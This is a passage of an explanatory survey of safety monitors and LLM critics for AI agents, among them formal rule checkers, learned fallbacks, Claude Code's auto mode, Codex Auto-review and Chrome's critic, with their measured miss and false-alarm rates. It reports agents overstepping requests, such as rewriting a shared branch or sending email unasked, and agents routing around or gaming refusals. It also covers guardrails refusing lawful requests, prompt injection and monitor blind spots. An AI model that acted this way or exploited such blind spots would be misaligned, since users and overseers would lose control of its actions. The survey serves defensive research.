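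Kamath and colleagues also rewrote the policies as AgentSpec rules. With these rules, an agent using Qwen3-32B obeyed the policy in 84% of shop tasks and 79% of airline tasks. They attribute the shortfall partly to AgentSpec's inability to express conditions on the state of the tools. But AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary Python functions, so another developer might have closed some of the gap. The agent completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec than with Agent-C, 39% against 36%. Agent-C was also slower, averaging 480 seconds per task against 409 for AgentSpec and 333 with no monitor.

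### ProbGuard predicts a violation

Some dangers build up through steps that are harmless one at a time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then goes to fetch a parcel. Its safety rule forbids being out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that waits until the tenth minute may leave the robot no time to return. A shield would act earlier, but somebody would have to write a model of how the robot and the house behave. ProbGuard learns this model from past runs.

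The developer first chooses a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether ten minutes have passed. Each combination is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the recorded runs went from one state to another and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. In the example, the robot turns on the stove in 31 of 184 transitions from the state "in the kitchen, stove off", or about 17%. The household version also adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that a transition missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero.

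ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the probability of never reaching an unsafe state, and intervenes if it is below a threshold. Suppose the robot is out of the kitchen with the stove on. At each step it returns with probability 0.5, stays out with probability 0.4 and exceeds the time limit with probability 0.1 (these numbers are invented). The probability that it returns in time is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene immediately.

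A formal monitor can intervene by stopping the task or by adding a warning to the model's prompt, which the model can ignore. ProbGuard tested both methods on household tasks with GPT-4o mini as the proposer.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 41% | 59% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29% | 49% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21% | 41% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5% | 20% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 3% | 10% |
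| Warn | 0.9 | 14% | 48% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented nearly all the unsafe behavior, but it also prevented most of the useful work. Warnings gave a better trade-off, with about as many tasks completed as under the most lenient stopping rule and half as much unsafe behavior. A developer who can't accept a 14% rate of unsafe behavior would still have to stop the robot more often.

ProbGuard also tests its monitor on the Apollo driving system. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms in six safe scenarios and warned of violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. At 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so its alarms did not distinguish safe scenarios from unsafe ones.

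ProbGuard estimates its probabilities from recorded runs, and a theorem bounds the error if the developer records enough of them. The household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, and the researchers used 30 per task. The theorem also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything relevant to what happens next. If a pot is about to boil dry and none of the facts records the water level, the prediction can be wrong however many runs the developer collects.

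### A learned monitor with a learned fallback

Stopping an agent is sometimes dangerous. If a language model is steering a car toward an obstacle, blocking its next command doesn't prevent the crash. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore train a monitor together with a fallback policy that takes over when the monitor flags a problem. They call the combined system ReGuard.

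It adapts the safety filters of control theory to agents that perceive the world through text. The developer defines a margin *ℓ*(*s*), which measures how far state *s* is from failure. For a car, this is the distance to the nearest obstacle or the edge of the road. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The safety value of a state is

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>t</sub> *ℓ*(*s*<sub>t</sub>)

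where π is a policy and *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state it leads to at time *t*. If the best possible steering would take the car past an obstacle with two meters to spare, the value is 2. If a collision is certain whatever the driver does, the value is negative. ReGuard estimates this value for each action the agent proposes. It lets the action through if the estimate is positive, and otherwise the fallback chooses the action with the best value.

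With the exact value, the monitor would intervene only when necessary and always in time. ReGuard has to approximate that value. Pandya and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a small language model, with about a billion parameters, to estimate it, so ReGuard offers no proof.

When ReGuard's fallback steered at every step, the simulated car reached its goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A policy with access to the exact positions succeeded in 85% and failed in 13%. GPT-5, prompted to act as a safety filter and using minimal reasoning, succeeded in 40% and failed in 59%.

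The monitor overestimated how often its fallback could prevent a crash. It flagged only 56% of the actions that led to a crash even when the fallback took over afterwards, but it wrongly flagged only about 1% of the actions from which the fallback could recover.

Another experiment shows why the monitor and the recovery policy need to fit together. Pandya and colleagues trained a second monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. Pairing it with a good recovery policy hardly improved the success rate, because it often flagged actions when a crash was already unavoidable. ReGuard improved the success rate of all three open-weight models they tested as drivers, without any retraining.

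In the much smaller shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within a $50 budget, compared with five for the model it was trained from, but GPT-4o also kept seven within budget with no guardrail. ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably reports failures, and the developer has to finalize the specification before training. A cart total is easy to simulate, unlike the consequences of an email to a customer.

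### Writing the specification

Even Agent-C's proof is only as good as the rules Agent-C enforces. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that writing specifications is the field's main bottleneck. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a planning language, kept their meaning.

Dantas and colleagues take both figures from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model reads a description of a planning problem and writes it in PDDL. A program then checks whether the result is equivalent to a correct version. Given no examples, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time but the right problem only 24.8% of the time. The 34.2% is the result for the best model that had received extra training, so the two figures aren't a range of uncertainty for one model.

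These figures also aren't an estimate of how often a current model would mistranslate a safety rule, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a planning problem describes a starting state and a goal rather than what an agent must never do. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their survey's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty. The benchmark does show that valid syntax is weak evidence of a correct translation.

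The rule "delete only branches that the user named" shows how a translation can go wrong. A correct version is

delete(*b*) ⇒ named(*b*)

A model might instead write

named(*b*) ⇒ may_delete(*b*)

This formula is also valid logic and looks similar, but while it permits the agent to delete the branches the user named, it doesn't forbid deleting others. A sound critic using it would approve deleting a colleague's branch. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, because the user sees a clean result from an exact checker.

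Kamath and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into Agent-C rules, and with Qwen3-8B as the proposer, these rules gave the same scores as the handwritten ones. The result covers a single policy, which already read like a list of procedures. Claude's rules also contained extra checks, so equal scores don't mean the two sets of rules are equivalent.

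### What 100% conformance means

In the Agent-C experiments, 100% conformance means that no tool call broke the rules as Kamath and colleagues wrote them. An agent that did nothing would also comply with the rule about opening orders.

Two of the published examples show how a written rule can differ from the policy behind it. The shop's policy lets the agent identify a customer by email or by name and zip code, but the sample rule accepts only the email lookup. By itself, the rule would refuse a customer whom the agent had properly identified by name and zip code. The policy also allows refunds to an existing gift card. The sample condition checks for "gift_card" in the payment identifier, so the refund tool or another rule must confirm that the card exists. The full set of rules may well cover both cases. If it didn't, the conformance score would still be 100%, though overly strict rules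 might show up as uncompleted tasks.

Robots have the further problem that a rule's meaning depends on the scene. "Never block an emergency exit" can't guide a robot until something has located the exits. In RoboGuard, a 2025 guardrail for robots, a trusted language model receives the general rules and a description of the robot's surroundings, then writes temporal logic formulas for that scene. One example is G ¬parked(doorway_2), which means "at every step, the robot is not parked in doorway 2". The model is trusted because the developers keep it separate from the model that plans the robot's actions, so the request that shaped the plan doesn't affect the formulas. A conventional program then adjusts the plan and can guarantee that the final version satisfies the formulas, but nothing guarantees that the trusted model found every exit.

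### Deciding whether a condition holds

Even when a rule is correct, the monitor has to determine whether its condition is true, and for a language agent the evidence may be a web page, a customer's message or a camera image. One household rule that o1 wrote for AgentSpec prohibited heating unsuitable objects on a stove. It failed on a kettle filled with wine because the function that checked the condition didn't classify the kettle as unsuitable. In the coding tests, one handwritten rule searched the program's source code for web addresses outside an approved list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how data moves through the program would be more accurate.

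Most conditions on τ-bench are easy to check because they depend on database entries, such as the owner of an order. The customer's consent is an exception. For rules that require it, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records that the customer has agreed. The solver can prove that this record exists before the agent changes an order. But the record depends on how a language model interprets a reply such as "I suppose that could work", and the proof does not check that interpretation.

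A monitor's logic can't correct errors made by the classifier that supplies its inputs. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from sending personal data outside the company, and the classifier recognizes 95% of the files containing such data. Even if the monitor enforces the rule exactly, it misses 5% of these files. If the agent tries to send 20 of them and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

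Developers can avoid some of these judgments by choosing conditions that software can record directly. CaMeL, a 2025 design for protecting agents against instructions hidden in the material they read, relies on one such condition, the origin of data. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which can't call tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and files. The software that runs the program labels every value with where it came from and who may see it, and the labels follow the value through each later step.

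Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to an address in the meeting minutes. The address comes from a document that several people can edit, and the address has a label that records this. A rule can then require the user's approval before the agent sends anything confidential to an address from such a document. The software only has to keep the labels correct, which ordinary, testable code can do, rather than decide whether the document looks suspicious.

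Origin is limited evidence, though, because a trusted colleague can type the wrong address and an outsider's document can be accurate. Somebody also still has to write the specification, deciding which origins are acceptable for which actions.

### One layer or three

AgentSpec, Agent-C and CaMeL mostly check whether an action fits the user's request and the rules. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no improvement to such a check can make it sufficient. Safe operation has three parts, and the information needed to verify each becomes available at a different time:

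- **Intent and policy.** A system can compare a plan with the user's request and the rules before it has observed anything.
- **Environment.** Only after observing its surroundings can the system establish that they are of a kind in which it is approved to operate.
- **Dynamics.** Only during the movement itself can the system verify that speed, force and distance stay within safe limits.

In one example, a care robot has to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock and bring water if someone needs it. The first of three safety layers rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours. The second blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. The third enforces the limit as the robot moves. The first layer could not have made the later decisions because it approved the plan before the system had observed the room or the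 corridor.

Each layer guarantees its own part with some probability, on the assumption that the layer before it has done its job. The probability that all three parts hold is the product

P(*U*) × P(*O* | *U*) × P(*F* | *U*, *O*)

where *U* stands for intent and policy, *O* for the environment and *F* for the dynamics. If each factor is 0.99, the result is about 0.97. If the developer knows only that each part holds 99% of the time overall, and not how the failures are related, the probability is still at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2, or 0.97. With 90% for each part, this lower bound falls to 0.70.

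Bensalem and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which none of 16 agents scored above 60% for safety, and scores were much lower for behavior than for content. They say this result is consistent with their argument but does not prove it.

According to Bensalem and colleagues, an earlier proposal by Dong and colleagues takes the opposing view that developers should build a single guardrail around the model's inputs and outputs. They would develop it as rigorously as other safety-critical systems, from written requirements to statistical certification. Bensalem and colleagues agree that this rigor is valuable but argue that the guardrail would still lack information that arrives later.

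Their argument is strong against a single check before execution but weaker against a monitor that runs at every step. They classify Agent-C as a check on intent and policy alone, yet it reads the current state of the database before each call. They also concede that a single component could contain all three stages. Checking at several times, with the information available at each, therefore matters more than how many programs do the checking. An agent that only edits records also has little need for the third layer, because a database has no physical momentum to account for.

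For robots, the case for separate layers is stronger. Bensalem and colleagues note that RoboGuard uses its description of the scene to write constraints on actions, but doesn't independently decide whether the robot should be operating in that scene. A robot could satisfy every constraint in a smoke-filled corridor where its cameras are unreliable. Their design would add that decision, but it still needs a probability for each layer. They list estimating those probabilities from an agent's runs as an open problem, because the steps of a run depend on one another and conditions change after deployment.

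## Can one language model judge another's actions?

A formal monitor can check that a customer's consent is on record, but it can't decide whether "I suppose that could work" was consent. Developers now often leave such judgments to a second language model, which reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. They can write the rules in ordinary English instead of an exact specification, but they then have to measure how reliably the model applies them.

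Three commercial agents have a critic of this kind. Google's Chrome browser has had the User Alignment Critic since December 2025, Claude Code got auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI's Codex got Auto-review in April.

### What each critic reviews and reads

Auto mode replaces the permission prompts that Claude Code otherwise shows users. Many actions never reach the critic, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The agent can read and search files without the classifier's review. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect those edits later. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

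The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, and also removes the results of tool calls because they might contain instructions from an attacker. The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, including mass deletions, leaks of internal data and changes that weaken security. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Under these instructions, a user who asks "can we fix this?" has not authorized a repair.

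In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode was now the default in Claude Code on several subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By mid-November, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto-review covers a narrower set of actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can change files only in certain folders and cannot use the network. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When the agent needs to act outside it, it requests approval, and a second Codex agent decides. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results. OpenAI withholds only the agent's private reasoning. In an account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) says the reviewer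 can approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorized it.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* for a separate reviewer because its goal differs from the agent's. They reason that an agent optimized to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle.

Chrome's critic reviews every action that the browsing agent proposes, such as putting a T-shirt in a shopping cart, and vetoes those that don't serve the user's stated goal. Because any web page may contain text written to mislead the agent, the critic receives only metadata about the action, never unfiltered page content. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, concedes that the critic has less context as a result but argues that its job is also simpler.

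| | Auto mode | Auto-review | User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Every proposed browser action |
| Withheld from the critic | The agent's prose and all tool results | The agent's private reasoning | Unfiltered web content |
| Published false-alarm rate | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | None |
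| Published miss rates | 17% of real overeager actions, 5.7% of synthetic leaks | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions, 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections | None |

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the agent reads. Parker gives no error rates, and neither does Berschadski (2026) in *Future Mode Part 2*, a later description of Chrome's critic for businesses.

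The rates for the two coding agents aren't comparable. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, of Codex's 10,000 actions, 720 went to Auto-review, which denied seven. That is about 1% of the actions reviewed but 0.07% of all actions. The false-alarm rate also depends on the users' approvals being correct. People approve almost everything, so some of the reviewer's refusals may have been right.

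The 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, it rose to 9.8%, although they judged that most of the missed cases weren't serious.

### Auto mode's two stages

Auto mode's classifier first gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before the final decision. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage and for the full process.

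| | Harmless actions blocked, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flagged, but it also clears about 11% of the overeager ones.

The 10,000 tool calls came from Anthropic's own employees. The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The 17% figure represents nine of those 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to recognize too.

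In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a set of changes waiting for colleagues to review). The agent then tries to overwrite the history of a branch on the shared server, which goes beyond the cleanup the user asked for. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier treated this as standing permission. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

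A critic can also block actions despite valid consent. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether guardrails allow an operation when the person asking is entitled to it. One setup, built on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, blocked every forbidden effect but rejected some lawful requests in every repetition of the test. The paper recommends choosing a set of lawful requests in advance, such as routine refunds, and rejecting any change to a guardrail that makes it refuse one of them.

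### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At auto mode's published rates, the classifier blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40, and about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. Roughly five out of six blocks are therefore mistaken, despite the low false-alarm rate.

The first stage alone would catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous actions but would block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage prevents about 800 of these false alarms but lets roughly one more dangerous action through.

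If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, the same classifier would block 83 of them, miss 17 and still raise about 40 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be correct. A user who judges the critic by how often its refusals seem reasonable is therefore partly measuring how often the agent proposes dangerous actions.

The number of misses grows with use. If a company's agents take a million actions a month and one in a thousand is dangerous, about 170 of those 1,000 dangerous actions would go through. A false alarm usually does less harm, because the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

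### Compared with human reviewers

Anthropic calls a 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. Few people seem to be that careful, since Anthropic reported in August that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

To test how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts allow a full comparison:

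| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers grew less attentive during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same.

The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study did not test auto mode's main weakness, which is handling cases where consent is unclear. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate from this study for either the testers or the classifier.

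Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks or working habits.

### Outside tests

Anthropic ran or commissioned all these tests of auto mode, and it brought in two outside companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on the part of the test set that Apollo had kept secret.

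The second company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against each of three Claude models. None succeeded with auto mode on, but only about 2 of 2,160 (0.09%) succeeded without it, so the test could hardly measure what auto mode added. The results for Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attempts succeeded 19% of the time with unrestricted access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review, although the sandbox may account for part of the difference. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

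Independent researchers found that auto mode performs much worse on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 requests for work on servers and software, written so that the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones, partly because more than a third of the 253 actions were file edits, which never reach the classifier.

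Of the 160 actions that reached it, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its decisions didn't separate the two on these tasks.

Ji and colleagues made the requests ambiguous on purpose and say that their results don't contradict Anthropic's rates for ordinary work. Their study also dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. But the requests tested the classifier's judgment of how far a user's permission extends, and mistakes in that judgment caused most of the misses Anthropic examined.

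### What should the critic know?

Anthropic tested the classifier with different parts of the transcript. Including the agent's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence. Leaving out the prose, the tool results and the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

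Without tool results, though, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or guessed it. Auto-review's critic receives the results, so it can check, but it also reads any text an attacker has placed in them.

Trusted software can supply some of the missing facts, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them. Since the March version, Anthropic has given the classifier more information about the environment. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the classifier receives the current state of the files. Before the agent uploads code, the system checks whether the destination is public or private.

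A critic can't reliably judge some commands without information about the project they run in. `make clean` runs whatever cleanup steps the project defines. In one project it may delete only temporary files, and in another it may delete the source code. If a critic receives the same information in both cases and blocks the command with probability *b*, its false-alarm rate is *b* and its miss rate is 1 − *b*, so the two add up to 100%. A more capable model can't lower this total without more information.

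Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, get that information by running the command first. Their system, Caper, works as follows:

1. It saves a copy of the sandbox in which the agent works.
2. It runs the proposed command there with the network disabled, and holds back the output.
3. It turns a record of everything the command did into a short report, which covers changed files, attempted network connections and any reading of passwords or other protected data.
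4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

In one test, a user asked the agent to update a database with a command that also deleted three of its tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the critic blocked the command.

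Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a requested tool does hidden damage, and paired each with a harmless task that has the same request and command. They then varied what the critic received.

| Information for the critic | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that the model predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
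| The same, plus effects observed in the trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects, no conversation | 1.0% | 0% |

Without a critic, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The critic was cautious about everything when it had to predict the effects, but it could tell the twins apart when it observed the effects. The last row suggests that the conversation can distract a critic that already has the facts. But no user would want the hidden damage in these tasks, so the critic had little need to work out what the user had authorized.

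Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode on these tasks, and 62.7% of the dangerous ones ended in harm. When they replaced the built-in classifier with Caper, 6.9% did. They used a GPT-5.6 model as the critic and an open-weight model as the agent in both cases, so the comparison is evidence about auto mode's design, not about how the product performs with Anthropic's own models.

Showing a critic the observed effects of an action doesn't make up for the critic's poor judgment. With a weaker model as the critic, observed effects cut the share of harmless twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A trial run also works only for effects that the system can undo. Caper can restore a deleted file, but it can't unsend an email, so it has to hold the email until the critic has judged it.

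### Critics that investigate

*SCOUT* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the critic look for evidence itself. The system checks agents that operate a computer through its screen. A language model first writes a checklist, without using tools, of what could be unsafe in that particular task. It receives the user's request, the first screenshot and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning, whose claims about safety may be wrong. It then works through the checklist with tools that can read files, inspect settings, operate the screen and retrieve earlier screenshots.

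In one case, a user asked the agent only to add recipients to an email, but the agent clicked "Send". SCOUT looked at the screen and found a "Sending" message. In another, it found that the agent had given everyone on the computer permission to read files containing passwords, a change the screenshots didn't show.

Chen, Yu and colleagues measured performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe runs that a critic detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100. All the critics in this table used GPT-5.6 Terra.

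| Critic | Tools | F1 for unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| VAGEN | yes | 29.4 |
| IRA | yes | 38.9 |
| SCOUT, checklist and investigation in one prompt | yes | 53.1 |
| ZeroGUI, reads every screenshot | no | 69.1 |
| SCOUT | yes | 75.4 |

Giving a critic tools was not enough to improve its judgments. VAGEN and IRA, two critics with tools that other researchers designed to check whether an agent had finished its task, did worse than a critic that only read screenshots. When SCOUT had to write its checklist and investigate in one prompt, the model used about 200 tokens of reasoning on the checklist, compared with about 1,600 when it wrote the checklist separately. It apparently started investigating before it had decided what to check. Comparisons between the critics are approximate, because each critic with tools judged its own fresh set of runs.

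SCOUT mostly judged finished runs, too late to prevent harm. In a small preliminary test, Chen, Yu and colleagues had it review each action beforehand and block those it judged unsafe. With this review, 19.8% of runs were unsafe, compared with 30.2% for the agent alone. Auto-review's critic can also run read-only checks before it decides, but OpenAI says it rarely does. A critic that investigates loses some of auto mode's protection, because the files it reads may contain text meant to mislead it.

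### Shared mistakes

Even a well-informed critic adds little if it misjudges the same actions as the proposer or the other critics. Suppose two critics each miss 17% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, about 3% of dangerous actions get past both. If the second critic misses half of the actions the first misses, 8.5% get past both, and if they miss exactly the same actions, 17% do.

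Such overlap appeared in the study with paid testers, who refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. A tester reviewing the 116 commands that got past the classifier would have caught just six.

Researchers usually measure overlap on questions with known answers. One standard measure is

*κ* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

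where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the share expected by chance. Two models with 90% accuracy would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, by chance. If they match on 91%, *κ* is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* refines this measure to take account of which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

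*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same trend. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the most accurate models also shared many errors across companies.

A language model that grades other models can favor those similar to itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges in the study favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A judge that shares another model's mistaken belief will mark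 the resulting wrong answer as correct.

Newer models still share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested agents on whole tasks instead of quiz questions. Two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their tasks. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 24% of the tasks where at least one did. The actual figure was 90%. Using models from different companies reduced the overlap, but one agent's odds of failing were still at least 18 times higher when the other had failed. Some of this overlap would occur between any two agents, because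 some tasks are harder than others.

In all three commercial agents, the critic and the proposer come from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes. Claude proposed the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test, so that test would reflect any mistakes the two share. The critic missed these actions at three times the rate it missed synthetic leaks. But the leaks may have been easier to recognize, so this doesn't establish that shared mistakes caused the difference.

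Critics can also fail together because they read the same misleading document. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested twelve small critics from four model families on payment approvals, with each critic reading one of three records. Whenever false evidence reliably led critics to approve a fraudulent payment, it affected only those that read the same record. A rule that required approvals based on at least two different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes blocked 7.4% and was no safer. For checks like these, adding a second source of evidence may help more than adding a second model that reads the same source. But when a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, the request may be the only record of what the user meant.

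### Judging its own work

The simplest way to get a critic is to ask the proposer a follow-up question in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with ten models in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They compared how a model rated an action right after taking it, in the same conversation, with how it rated that action in a new conversation. The models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct in the original conversation. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the original one.

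The bias was stronger for bad work than for good work, so it also made the ratings worse at separating the two. In a new conversation, a model rated a working piece of code above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model was asked for the rating as a follow-up, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help.

Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came from the action appearing in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Developers can therefore avoid most of the bias by copying the action into a new conversation, even with the same model. Auto mode, Auto-review and Chrome's critic all make their decisions separately from the agent's conversation.

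A developer who asks the follow-up question instead may not discover the problem in testing, because test sets usually contain fixed examples that other models or people wrote. When Khullar and colleagues had a model rate another model's code in the follow-up format, it again ranked working code above faulty code 99% of the time. The weakness appeared only when the model judged code it had just written, as a self-reviewing agent does in use.

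## What does the agent do after a refusal?

When a critic refuses an action, the task is still unfinished, and the model has to choose the next step. Suppose the critic has just blocked the command to delete every remote branch matching a pattern. The agent can respond in five ways.

| Response | In the branch example |
|---|---|
| Safe alternative | The agent deletes only local branches whose changes are already in the main version |
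| Request to the user | It lists the branches and asks which ones the user meant |
| Stall | It gives up, or keeps working without getting closer to finishing |
| Repeat | It proposes the same deletion again, perhaps in different words |
| Routing around | It gets the same branches deleted by an action that the critic doesn't see or doesn't refuse |

A safe alternative can look like routing around the refusal, because in both cases the agent tries something else. The difference depends on why the critic refused. If it rejected the method, such as downloading a package from an unapproved site, then getting the package from an approved site is a safe alternative. If it rejected the result, such as the loss of a colleague's work, then any other way of producing that result is routing around the refusal. An agent that receives only the word "denied" can't tell whether the method or the result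 was rejected.

### What coding agents do

OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions includes seven refusals. Codex continued by a safer path after four of them and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Trębacz and colleagues say that across OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution by itself after more than half of refusals. They also watch for attempts to game the reviewer, but don't say how common these attempts are.

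Agents behave differently when a refusal comes without an explanation. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 89 command-line tasks to 12 combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Under their strictest policy, the operating system blocked most websites, made most folders read-only and withheld administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they learned of each limit from an ordinary error message. To the agent, this resembles a critic that refuses without giving a reason, although the operating system doesn't weigh proposals as a critic does.

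Seven of the tasks became impossible under the policy. These were the results on the other 82:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
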